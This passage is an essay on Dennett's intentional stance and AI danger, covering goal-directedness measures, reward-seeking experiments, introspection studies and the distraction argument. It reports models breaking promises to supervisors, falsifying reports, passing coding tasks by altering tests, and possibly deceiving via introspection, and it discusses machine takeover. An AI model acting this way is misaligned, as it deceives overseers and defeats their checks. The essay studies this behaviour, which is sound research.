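Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and saw nothing to fear in superintelligent computers. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, quotes him as writing that such computers have, "literally speaking," no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. Searle allowed that consciousness does not matter for many purposes, such as flying airplanes or winning at chess. But he argued that fearing a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its malice is real, and that malice cannot be real without consciousness.

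Searle may be right that computers won't be malicious. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his attack on the idea of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But the usual examples in this debate involve no malice. In 2019 Chalmers mentioned Bostrom's paperclip-making machine, which gets rid of people because they take up space, and another machine that is supposed to make people happy but takes a smile as the test of happiness, so it plasters smiles on faces.

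Hibbard replied that Searle had things backward, because the danger of AI lies in its behavior. Computers that drive cars can already hurt people, and computers that ran the world economy could hurt many more. He also worried that people would use superintelligent machines as tools for competing with one another, and that the competition would lead them to neglect the risks. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credited Searle with drawing out real ambiguities in the concepts of mind and subjectivity, but found that he barely engaged with Bostrom's ideas. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Searle had compared a human mind with a spell-checker and concluded that no computational system could ever have psychological states, when the comparison shows at most that spell-checkers lack them.

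The philosopher Alva Noë came closer to Dennett's own concerns. In a 2017 radio interview, Dennett had said that the risk of takeover is real but that people misunderstand it. The danger, he said, is that people will depend too much on machines, not that machines will become autonomous. Noë responded in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, sharing the worry about dependence and arguing that machines would not become autonomous. He wrote that even the smartest computers are tools, and "their intentions are our intentions." When a self-driving car intends to avoid an obstacle, it is only doing what its makers designed it to do, whereas even the most primitive organism at least seems to have interests of its own, such as light, food and survival.

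Dennett could accept Noë's conclusion but not his reason for it. The sleeper's robot would also be doing what its maker designed it to do until another robot talked it out of its mission. After that, its intentions would not be the sleeper's in any useful sense.

Noë's contrast has some merit, because things can go well or badly for a bacterium, whereas a chess program gains nothing by winning. But something can have a goal without having an interest in the outcome. The chess program will take your queen although it has no stake in the game. Dennett's essay gives an even better example of how little a goal requires. A newly hatched cuckoo looks around the nest for other eggs, which would grow into rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, and tries to roll them over the edge. It can destroy the eggs without knowing why it does so.

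### Goals and the power to achieve them

The replies to Searle and Noë suggest a more general argument:

1. If the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behavior by crediting it with a certain goal, the system will usually do what furthers that goal.
2. If the system is also powerful enough, it will often succeed, even against people who want something else.
3. Neither of these things depends on whether the system is conscious or where it got its goal.
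4. So an unconscious machine whose goals derive from its makers could still be dangerous to them.

In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Chalmers puts the point more casually, saying that AI with goals and the power to achieve them is "already enough to get the party going". The argument shows only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone will build one or that its goals will conflict with what people want.

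Dennett accepted what premise 3 says about consciousness when he answered Stuart Russell's question about unconscious programs that pursue goals. Russell had offered DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as an example from a very small world. Dennett replied that a program can analyze causes and effects without any acquaintance with its own inner states. He later added that a system can unconsciously test hypotheses internally before trying them out in the world. Those are most of the abilities an agent needs for planning. Dennett thought unlimited self-scrutiny was distinctive of human consciousness and absent in all other animals, many of which are dangerous without it.

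He objected instead that existing systems had no goals of the relevant kind. Deep learning had produced wonderful "pattern-finding fabrics," he said, but nobody had made them into "anything like an agent with its own goals". He also wanted people to drop the habit of treating AIs as agents when they are not. This advice is surprising because Dennett invented the intentional stance and had recommended treating a chess computer as an agent in 1971.

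Dennett told the Brooklyn audience about a teaching assistant who shook the robot Cog's hand and screamed "It's alive!" The arm was clamped to a bench at the time, not attached to the robot, but its springy joints and smooth movement were enough to make it seem alive. Her reaction was an impression of life, whereas the intentional stance is a method of prediction, judged by whether it works over many cases. Dennett could consistently say that the method works for AlphaGo, that it reveals little about Cog, and that a voice assistant's friendly manner is irrelevant to it.

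If no goal is original, a machine's "own" goals can't be goals that came from nowhere. A passage in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of Dennett's *True Believers*, suggests what he could mean by the phrase. A thermostat may "believe" that a room is too cold, but little ties that belief to the room, because the same device attached to other equipment would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat is given several ways to sense the temperature, then a visual system, then more ways to act, it becomes harder and harder to switch to a new job, because it will register the change in its surroundings and respond. Such a machine could tell that it was in Panama, which the vending machine can't do. Dennett wrote that there is "no magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people.

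On this account, a goal belongs to a system to the extent that its makers can't easily replace it by changing what is attached to the system. The intentional stance therefore undermines the skepticism of Searle and Noë, who rule out machine goals in advance. It is compatible with Dennett's view that the systems of 2019 were still near the thermostat's end of the scale. His view is a claim about the state of engineering, so new machines can make it false.

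### Putting a number on a goal

If goals come in degrees, we would want a way to measure them. Dennett's writings offer little help, for two reasons that the philosopher Stephen Stich identified in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011). First, Dennett called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, and did not commit to a view of what inside a system corresponds to them. He imagined a woman named Mary and two robots with her dispositions, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's, while Sally gets the same results with a quite different program. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Second, the method assumes an ideally rational agent, which believes and does what it ought to. Stich thought Dennett's theory would be close to the truth without its instrumentalism and its "infatuation with idealized rationality".

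In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues kept Dennett's instrumentalism but dropped the assumption of ideal rationality. They started from his idea that people may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps to predict it, and asked how much it helps. They also cited him among the people who had warned about AI agents and called for non-agentic AI.

Their measure compares two predictions of a system's choices. One comes from a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The other comes from pure chance. The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

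MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, and U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the goal. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The model of a goal-seeking agent is π_maxent, "max" means using the skill level that predicts best, and E_π is an average over the system's actual behavior. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

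Take a system that faces two options and picks the better one 90 percent of the time. The model gives the better option a probability q, and chance gives it ½. When the system picks the better option, the model's advantage is log q − log ½, or log 2q. When it picks the worse one, the advantage is log 2(1 − q), which is negative if q is above ½. The average advantage is

0.9 × log 2q + 0.1 × log 2(1 − q).

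This is greatest when q is 0.9, where it equals 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. A system that flips a coin scores 0, and one that always picks the better option scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19.

An observer can also read the score as evidence. A single choice is weak evidence, but eighteen good choices and two bad ones favor the goal-seeking model over chance by about 1,600 to 1. Larger problems allow higher scores because they give a system more chances to show a goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that reliably runs away from the cheese scores as high as one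 that reliably finds it, because neither result looks like chance.

Often nobody knows which goal to test for. Someone might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. In such cases, the measure can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the program's behavior. The choice of class matters a great deal, because if it includes a function that rewards exactly what the system happens to do, any perfectly predictable system will get the top score. Experiments with the measure have so far been small, using systems far simpler than a language model.

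Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later, or only wants to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wants to win is hard to distinguish from one who wants to win in under an hour. They also point out that the method treats the system as the only agent. If two mice are after the same cheese and each watches the other, the causal diagram contains loops, and the known methods for solving such problems require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

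Dennett could accept most of this. He had always said that only someone who uses the intentional stance can see the pattern, and that there may be no fact about exactly which belief or desire a system has. He also insisted that how well the stance works is an objective matter, and Rajcic and Søgaard's examples don't refute that. The problem of several agents is more serious, because the machines people worry about would constantly deal with people and other machines. In the tennis example, which of the two goals the player has makes no difference to her opponent until a match lasts longer than an hour. To find out which she has, one has to create a situation where the two goals call for different actions.

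### Changing what a model believes

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety testing group Apollo Research, did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They were studying reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, a tendency they call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, much as the vending machine treats quarters and quarter-balboas alike.

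The researchers solved this by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one style of computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. Training the beliefs into the model also worked better than stating them in a prompt, because a model may disbelieve a prompt or recognize it as a test.

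If G is the grader, D the developers, f a style of code and ¬f its opposite, the result is the gap

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of a copy's answers that use style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set the two preferences against each other because of a problem in the early trials, where each set of documents described only one. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. This is just the kind of reasoning one would expect from the intentional stance, since the same behavior can come from different combinations of belief and desire.

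Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please one party or another, so they already knew the models' goals. On short programming tasks, a model trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 percentage points when the style being tested was a compact way of building lists. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

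They then examined four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law, so the models had not just become more suggestible in general.

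A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87 percent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the reverse. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version lied far less when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, but the experiment had not taught it to lie, since its rate was already close to 87 percent before it saw any documents. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

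The method also detected models that cheat. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests. On the same measure of coding style, this version's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

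The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main tests. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Even so, the result is good evidence that something in the late version works like a goal, because when the experimenters changed a belief, the behavior changed as one would predict for an agent that wants the grader's approval.

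It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine's intentions are ours. The late version believed that the leadership wanted it to keep its promise, and it broke the promise anyway. Noë could reply that OpenAI built the grader too, so a wish to please the grader still comes from OpenAI. That is true in the way that human desires come from genes, but we can't predict what the system will do just from knowing where its goal originated.

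### Whether belief and desire fit language models

A language model can take on almost any character that a prompt describes, so it is hard to fit into a theory about stable beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but argues that attributing beliefs to them can be much harder than attributing beliefs to people or animals, because a model's beliefs depend far more on context and change easily with it. If a prompt describes a situation, the model may take the description as an instruction to play a part. If it then says something false, an observer can't easily tell whether it is lying, mistaken or acting.

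This is a better objection than Searle's because it uses Dennett's own standard. If the beliefs we ascribe to a model in one conversation don't help us predict what it does in the next, the model as a whole is a poor intentional system, even if they work well within each conversation. Højmark and colleagues make a similar concession when they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task rather than a fixed trait. Unstable goals would make it hard for a machine to carry out a long plan against people, but they would also make its behavior harder to predict.

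The stance seems to fit more capable models better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the beliefs that researchers can elicit from a model predict what it does. Talk of belief was not very productive for early language models, but highly capable ones were coherent enough that it predicted their behavior well. The study leaves open what would justify using the word "belief", but Dennett had answered that question in 1981, when he said that reliable prediction is all there is to being a believer.

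Some philosophers reach a similar result without Dennett's theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that use a language model to keep and act on plans and memories written in ordinary English. It applies a test that Fodor proposed in 1987 for when a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires, and concludes that it is hard to deny that these agents pass. So Fodor's test admits some artifacts, although he had dismissed the vending machine out of hand. The main dissenters think that a believer's internal organization must resemble a human's, which a language agent's does not.

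*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a middle position called modest inflationism. It allows us to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as those words carry no heavy metaphysical meaning, but is much more cautious about attributing conscious experience. It compares this to the way people say a dog wants to go out without supposing that the dog's wants are exactly like their own. Dennett had said much the same about the mouse and the cheese. The argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on a stronger sense of "wanting", only on what a system pursues and how well it can get it.

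## Whether the machines understand what they do

A machine can pursue a goal effectively without understanding what it is doing. Dennett called the machines of 2015 "clueless", and this lack of understanding was his main charge against them. The charge is complicated because he had long argued that most clever behavior in nature comes from creatures, and parts of creatures, that are clueless too.

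### Darwin, Turing and mindless skill

Dennett liked to introduce the idea with an 1868 criticism of Darwin. Robert MacKenzie complained that, on Darwin's theory, a maker could produce a flawless machine with no idea how to build one. He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" that put ignorance in the place of wisdom. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (2009), Dennett adopted the phrase as a good description of natural selection. Animals have offspring that vary a little, the variants that cope better leave more offspring, and over many generations this produces wings and eyes without anything in the process having to know what an eye is for.

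Alan Turing did something similar for calculation. Before him, "computer" was a job that required understanding mathematics. Turing saw that a calculation can be broken into steps so simple that they require no understanding, such as reading a symbol, replacing it and moving one place to the left. A machine can add two binary numbers by following a short table of rules, such as writing 0 and carrying 1 when it finds two 1s in a column. It gets every sum right without understanding what a number is.

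Dennett called what Darwin and Turing had discovered "competence without comprehension". In a 2012 essay for The Atlantic, quoted at length in *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (Durusau, 2014), he blamed schools for making the idea hard to accept, because they teach children to comprehend first and become competent as a result. Dennett thought this was nearly always the right approach for human beings, but he suspected that it also caused much of the skepticism about evolution and AI. He wrote that many people find it repugnant that something mindless could produce competence at the human level, "or divine level!"

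An animal may not know the reason for its behavior. Some gazelles make high leaps while running from lions, which is tiring and dangerous. Dennett explained to the physicist Sean Carroll (2020), in *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*, that the leaps are a way of showing off. A gazelle that can manage them is probably too fast to catch, so the lion goes after a weaker one. Both animals benefit, but neither knows why it behaves as it does. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". *Dennett’s Project. A review of From Bacteria to Bach and Back* quotes his summary from 2017: "There were reasons long before there were reason-representers".

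### Comprehension by degrees

In *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (June 2019), the philosopher Henry Shevlin worried that this account makes a cuckoo sound no better than a ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in a cell. A cuckoo at least seems to recognize things. Dennett agreed that the cuckoo has what he called behavioral comprehension. The female watches another bird's nest, waits until the owner has laid her eggs and flown off, and then adds an egg of her own. She can't explain any of this, and no single part of her brain understands anything. Comprehension, Dennett said, "is the product of multiple layers of competence." In 1971 he had similarly said that a theorist must explain intelligence by describing parts that don't have it.

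He also sorted creatures by how they try out new behavior, in a scheme he called the Tower of Generate and Test. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed habits, and the ones with bad habits die. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat whatever brings a reward. Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads before risking it. Gregorian creatures borrow tools for thinking from their culture, especially words. Dennett told Shevlin that there are thresholds between these kinds but no sharp lines, because there are always many intermediate cases in nature.

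Replying to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) recommended "treating lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis". This means crediting an animal only with competence until the evidence requires more. He was writing about the evolution of minds, but the same rule suits machines.

Dennett thought the highest degree of comprehension comes with unlimited self-scrutiny, which he found only in people. He told Carroll that a frog chooses among opportunities all day but shows no sign of being able to think about them as opportunities. A person can sense something, notice that she senses it, and notice that she notices, and each step gives her something new to think about. Dennett believed language makes this possible, because people who can question one another can learn to question themselves.

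Dennett wrote in 2019 that machines did "not (yet)" have the capacity for self-criticism that would let them think about their own thinking and goals. A few months later he told Shevlin that Google Translate was stunningly competent but had no comprehension yet, and that proper comprehension was orders of magnitude away, though not impossible. So "clueless" described existing machines, and Dennett's theory sets no permanent limit on what later ones might understand.

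Dennett's remarks also suggest how to recognize different degrees of comprehension. A system with a little comprehension adapts sensibly when circumstances change. One with more can give reasons for what it does and change course when somebody offers a better reason. One with human-like comprehension can also question its own states and reasons any number of times.

### From a pocket calculator to a checked proof

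A pocket calculator divides 90 by 40 and displays 2.25, whether its user is sharing out money or hiring 40-seat buses for 90 people. A child who understands the bus question will answer three. By Dennett's standards, even a little comprehension would require the calculator to respond to what the numbers are for, which it cannot do.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is a harder case. Carroll suggested that the program doesn't know why it places a stone, much as the gazelle doesn't know why it leaps, and Dennett agreed. But AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, and it explores possible continuations before it moves, which puts it on the Popperian level of Dennett's tower. It adapts to whatever an opponent does, so it has at least behavioral comprehension of Go, but it cannot represent its reasons. Human professionals have learned much from studying such programs' games, but they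 had to work out the reasons for themselves, as biologists did with the gazelles. AlphaGo would understand more if it could tell a student why a move works, or reconsider the move when the student pointed out a flaw.

A language model can at least try to do both. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis as signs of how far such models have come. A second program, the checker, confirms that every line of such a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker is a clear example of Turing's mindless skill. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, but this doesn't show whether the prover understood it, because the checker would also accept the same lines if a blind search had found them.

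Blind search doesn't find long proofs, however. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model that finds the proof must be very good at telling promising steps from useless ones, which is a good deal of behavioral comprehension. Better evidence of comprehension would come from asking it which assumptions the theorem really needs, giving it a similar problem where the argument almost works, or handing it a faulty draft to see whether it finds the gap before the checker does.

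Current models also write out their reasoning, criticize it and start again, which looks like the self-criticism that Dennett found missing in 2019. He told Shevlin that he got access to his own mind the same way he got access to Shevlin's, "by asking myself questions and seeing what I say." By that standard, a model that questions and corrects its own draft is doing something fairly close to what people do, even if, as Dennett might have objected, it is only reading its own text.

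### The mugs without steam

The same models can fail at tasks that most people find trivial. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that are easy to explain, need only common sense or ordinary perception, and make an advanced model look absurd if it misses them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had missed it at least once in four attempts. They then built families of four closely related questions around the ones they kept, for a total of 544.

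The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent. The gap between the consistency score and the four-try score was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least consistent.

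Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885). The best models' scores therefore fit an unreliable ability better than a deep misunderstanding of particular tasks. The questions also came from a search for failures, so the error rate on ordinary questions is probably lower. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

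Some of the failures count against comprehension. Someone who solves a problem but misses a trivial variant of it has probably not fully understood the original, and comprehension in Dennett's behavioral sense depends on coping with such changes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than it did with text and symbols. The reason may be that a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading, whereas a person who miscounts the mugs can usually correct the mistake by looking again.

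If comprehension consists of layers of competence, rather than being a single thing that a system either has or lacks, a system can have excellent layers for mathematics and poor ones for vision. It could then prove a deep theorem and fail to count mugs without faking either. Dennett enjoyed showing his students that they were wrong about their own eyesight. Most people think they see color all the way out to the edge of their vision, for example, and they don't, but nobody concludes that the students understand nothing. The failure to count mugs shows that a model's skill in one area is a poor guide to its skill in another, even when the second seems much easier.

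### Asking a model what it is thinking

Dennett's hardest requirement concerns a system's access to its own states, and conversation can't settle whether a language model has such access. The text that models learn from includes many descriptions of people's inner lives, so a model can talk convincingly about its thoughts without examining its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by planting a known "thought" in a model and checking whether the model reported it.

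Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models could notice changes to their own internal activity. He recorded the activity inside a model as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activity for a control text. The difference represented something like "all caps". He told the model that he might inject thoughts into its processing, added this difference to its internal activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written any words that could have given the answer away. With the best choice of layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

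The experimenter has to ask whether the model notices an unusual thought, rather than what it is thinking about. If a model has been stimulated so that it tends to say "love" and is asked what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and then produce that word without having recognized anything about its own state. To answer yes or no correctly, it has to register that the thought is there. Lindsey inferred from this that the models had some representation of their own states, but he did not observe one directly.

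In another experiment, closer to planning, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Its usual answer was that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the idea of bread into the model's activity before that point, its answer was that the word was intended. So the answer depended on an earlier internal state as well as on how odd the word looked on the page. This is roughly like a person checking what she had been about to say. Models could also keep an idea active while writing about something else. When Lindsey told one to think about aquariums while it copied out an unrelated sentence, the pattern of activity for aquariums became stronger. When he told it not to think about them, the pattern was weaker but still above its normal level.

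Models may also be able to detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When asked about it afterward, the model almost always denied that anything had happened. But when the researchers decoded its intermediate layers, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. If the document had merely made the model more suggestible, it would also have produced many more false alarms, but those increased by only 0.6 percent.

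Naming the concept was harder. With nine possible concepts, a perfect answer would carry log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of information. The Qwen model's answers carried 0.61 bits at first, equivalent to narrowing the nine candidates to about six, and 1.05 bits with prompting, equivalent to narrowing them to a little more than four.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) keeps these abilities apart by measuring several rates:

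- detection: P(detect | injection)
- false positives: P(detect | no injection)
- introspection: P(detect and identify | injection)

A model counts as aware of injected concepts only if it reports noticing something more often when a concept has been injected than when none has, which rules out a model that always says yes. The experimenters can also begin the model's answer as if it had already noticed something, to see whether it can name a concept that it would not have reported unprompted. Of 500 concepts, 242 had a detection rate of at least 32 percent. A simple statistical model based only on the injected patterns explained 44 percent of the variation in detection. Detection therefore depends a good deal on which concept is injected, more than one would expect if the model had a general ability to monitor itself.

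These results begin to meet Dennett's criteria. They show that models can sometimes report one of their own states accurately, and that the report depends on the state. This is one level of reflection, but Dennett asked for scrutiny that can go on indefinitely, and none of these experiments tests whether a model can notice that it has noticed something. Lindsey found that the models usually failed. Even when they succeeded, they added details that he could not verify and suspected they had made up, such as that the thought was "overly intense". He also mentions that models can misdescribe how they do calculations, so a model's explanation of how it found a proof may be wrong even if the proof is right.

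Lindsey's standard is stricter than Dennett's in one respect. Lindsey does not count anything that a model could infer from reading its own output, whereas Dennett thought that people learn about themselves largely by listening to what they say. Dennett also had a low opinion of human introspection. He asked Carroll to imagine three cows in a field, one brown and two mottled. Carroll did so at once but had no idea how he had done it. Still, people can usually say which thought they are having, and noticing a loud, intrusive thought only one time in five would be a medical concern in a person. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that language models have no access to their own states, but not to credit them with human-level comprehension.

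### Clueless and dangerous

Suppose that the null hypothesis stands and the machines are still clueless. Dennett's contrast between clueless machines and usurping ones would then seem to imply that people have nothing to fear except their own misplaced trust. In 2019 Dennett came close to saying so. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had written that such machines are "helpless by themselves", and explained that they are helpless because they are not agents at all. They cannot be moved by reasons that somebody presents to them. The argument seems to be:

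1. Existing machines do not comprehend what they do and cannot respond to reasons.
2. Anything like that is helpless unless people use it or give it authority.
3. So existing machines are dangerous only through the people who use or trust them.

Dennett's own account of evolution contradicts the second premise. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest, though nobody gave it authority over them. A virus understands nothing, yet it can kill millions of people despite their efforts to stop it. In his conversation with Carroll, Dennett agreed that frogs are agents because they fend for themselves, although no one can reason with a frog. He also said that "you can't argue a bear out of what it's doing". He meant that bears are not morally responsible, but they can still do harm. Only a moral agent has to respond to reasons, and a powerful agent is more dangerous if it doesn't.

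In the same conversation Dennett imagined throwing away a drone's remote control and letting it run itself. He called this "pretty dangerous" and added that people are more dangerous still, because they have millions of degrees of freedom and nobody else controls them. By degrees of freedom he meant the different things an agent could do or think about. A machine might have many of them and use them skillfully without reflecting on itself.

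A defender of Dennett could narrow the second premise. Natural selection shaped the cuckoo's trick over many generations in a fairly stable world, and the trick would fail in a different one. A machine taking control from people would have to do many new things in the right order while people tried to stop it. Perhaps nothing can do that without comprehension. This narrower premise is much more plausible, but it requires only behavioral comprehension, the ability to adapt and anticipate. AlphaGo had enough of this ability to beat a champion who could also reflect on his reasons.

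Unreliability gives people some protection. A machine that gets each step of a plan right 97 percent of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only 54 percent of the time. If it can recognize a failed step and retry it once, the figure rises to about 98 percent. The protection works best where mistakes are irreversible or where the machine can't tell that it has made one, so better self-monitoring would weaken it. Lindsey notes that introspective models might be able to explain their decisions more honestly, but that the same ability might help them deceive people.

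## The argument that fear of superintelligence distracts from nearer dangers

Someone can accept that a machine without comprehension might do great harm and still think people should worry about something else. Dennett often argued this way. The argument holds even if superintelligence is possible, as long as the effort spent thinking about it would do more good elsewhere.

### Dennett's versions

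In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, in a passage that Goebel reproduces, Dennett wrote that thinking about the singularity "deflects our attention" from dependence on the Internet, a much more serious threat that had already arrived. He asked how many organizations had a plan for operating if the Internet crashed. Oil companies would still have to get fuel to local distributors, banks to conduct transactions, and hospitals to update their records. He admired the network's decentralized engineering but still thought it was fragile.

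By 2015 Dennett saw the surrender of control to machines as the nearer danger, and used the Internet crash as a supporting example. He imagined someone saying that it is prudent to start preparing for the singularity now, whether it is ten years away or a thousand, and answered that the nearer disaster could happen without any further breakthroughs. In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, he called the fear of superintelligence "preposterous". This criticism differs from the argument about distraction, because a preposterous fear deserves no attention even if it doesn't distract from other dangers.

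The distraction argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention to superintelligence reduces the attention people give to nearer dangers.
2. The nearer dangers are likelier or more urgent.
3. Work on superintelligence does little to reduce the nearer dangers.
4. So people should shift attention from superintelligence to the nearer dangers.

Many other critics have made this argument since 2023, but the nearer dangers they cite are usually biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. Most of the evidence concerns their version of the argument and doesn't always apply to Dennett's.

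### Chalmers's hundred people

Dennett and Drew McDermott, another contributor to the 2012 symposium, both thought the singularity was a poor use of time. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, more important. Chalmers replied to both that a topic can matter even if another matters more, and that the world has enough people to think about many problems. If there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Their work might not improve the outcome, but nobody could judge that without doing a good deal of the thinking first. Thousands of people could still think about the Internet and millions about the environment, as they already did.

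McDermott's example also poses a problem for Dennett's, because if a more important topic makes every lesser one a distraction, McDermott could have told Dennett to stop worrying about the Internet.

Chalmers didn't explain how he arrived at a hundred, but a simple model makes the number look reasonable. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a danger does the same amount of good, so that the first few people matter a great deal and later ones matter less. The value of adding one more person is then roughly proportional to

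p × L / n,

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause and n is the number of people already working on it. Give a singularity gone wrong a probability of 0.01, give a collapse of the Internet a probability of 0.5, and treat the two losses as equal. With 100 people on the first problem and 5,000 on the second, the values are 0.01/100 and 0.5/5,000. Both equal 0.0001, so moving someone from one problem to the other would gain nothing.

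In this example, a person who considers the Internet fifty times as important as the singularity still wants a hundred people working on the singularity. If only ten were, the next recruit would do ten times as much good there as on the Internet, but if a thousand were, the next recruit would do ten times as much good on the Internet. So the conclusion depends on how many people already work on each problem, as well as on the three premises. The distraction argument could therefore have been wrong in 2012 and become right later, as superintelligence attracted more people and money.

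People are not interchangeable in the way the model requires. A philosopher of mind can do little to help a bank that needs a backup network, but may have something useful to say about whether a machine can have goals. The year Chalmers spent on the singularity probably took very little away from the work of protecting the Internet. Dennett's own commentary took up ten pages of the journal, most of them about consciousness.

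Dennett had a point when he called the subject a pastime, since very little of the discussion in the 26 commentaries was preparation for a disaster. By Chalmers's count, about twelve dealt mainly with whether there would be a singularity or human-level AI at all, and only three dealt mainly with how to handle one. The others covered the likely character of a singularity, consciousness, personal identity, and links to theology and science fiction.

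### What five headlines do to a reader

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw individual readers' attention away from nearer dangers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

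Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

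The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average rating.

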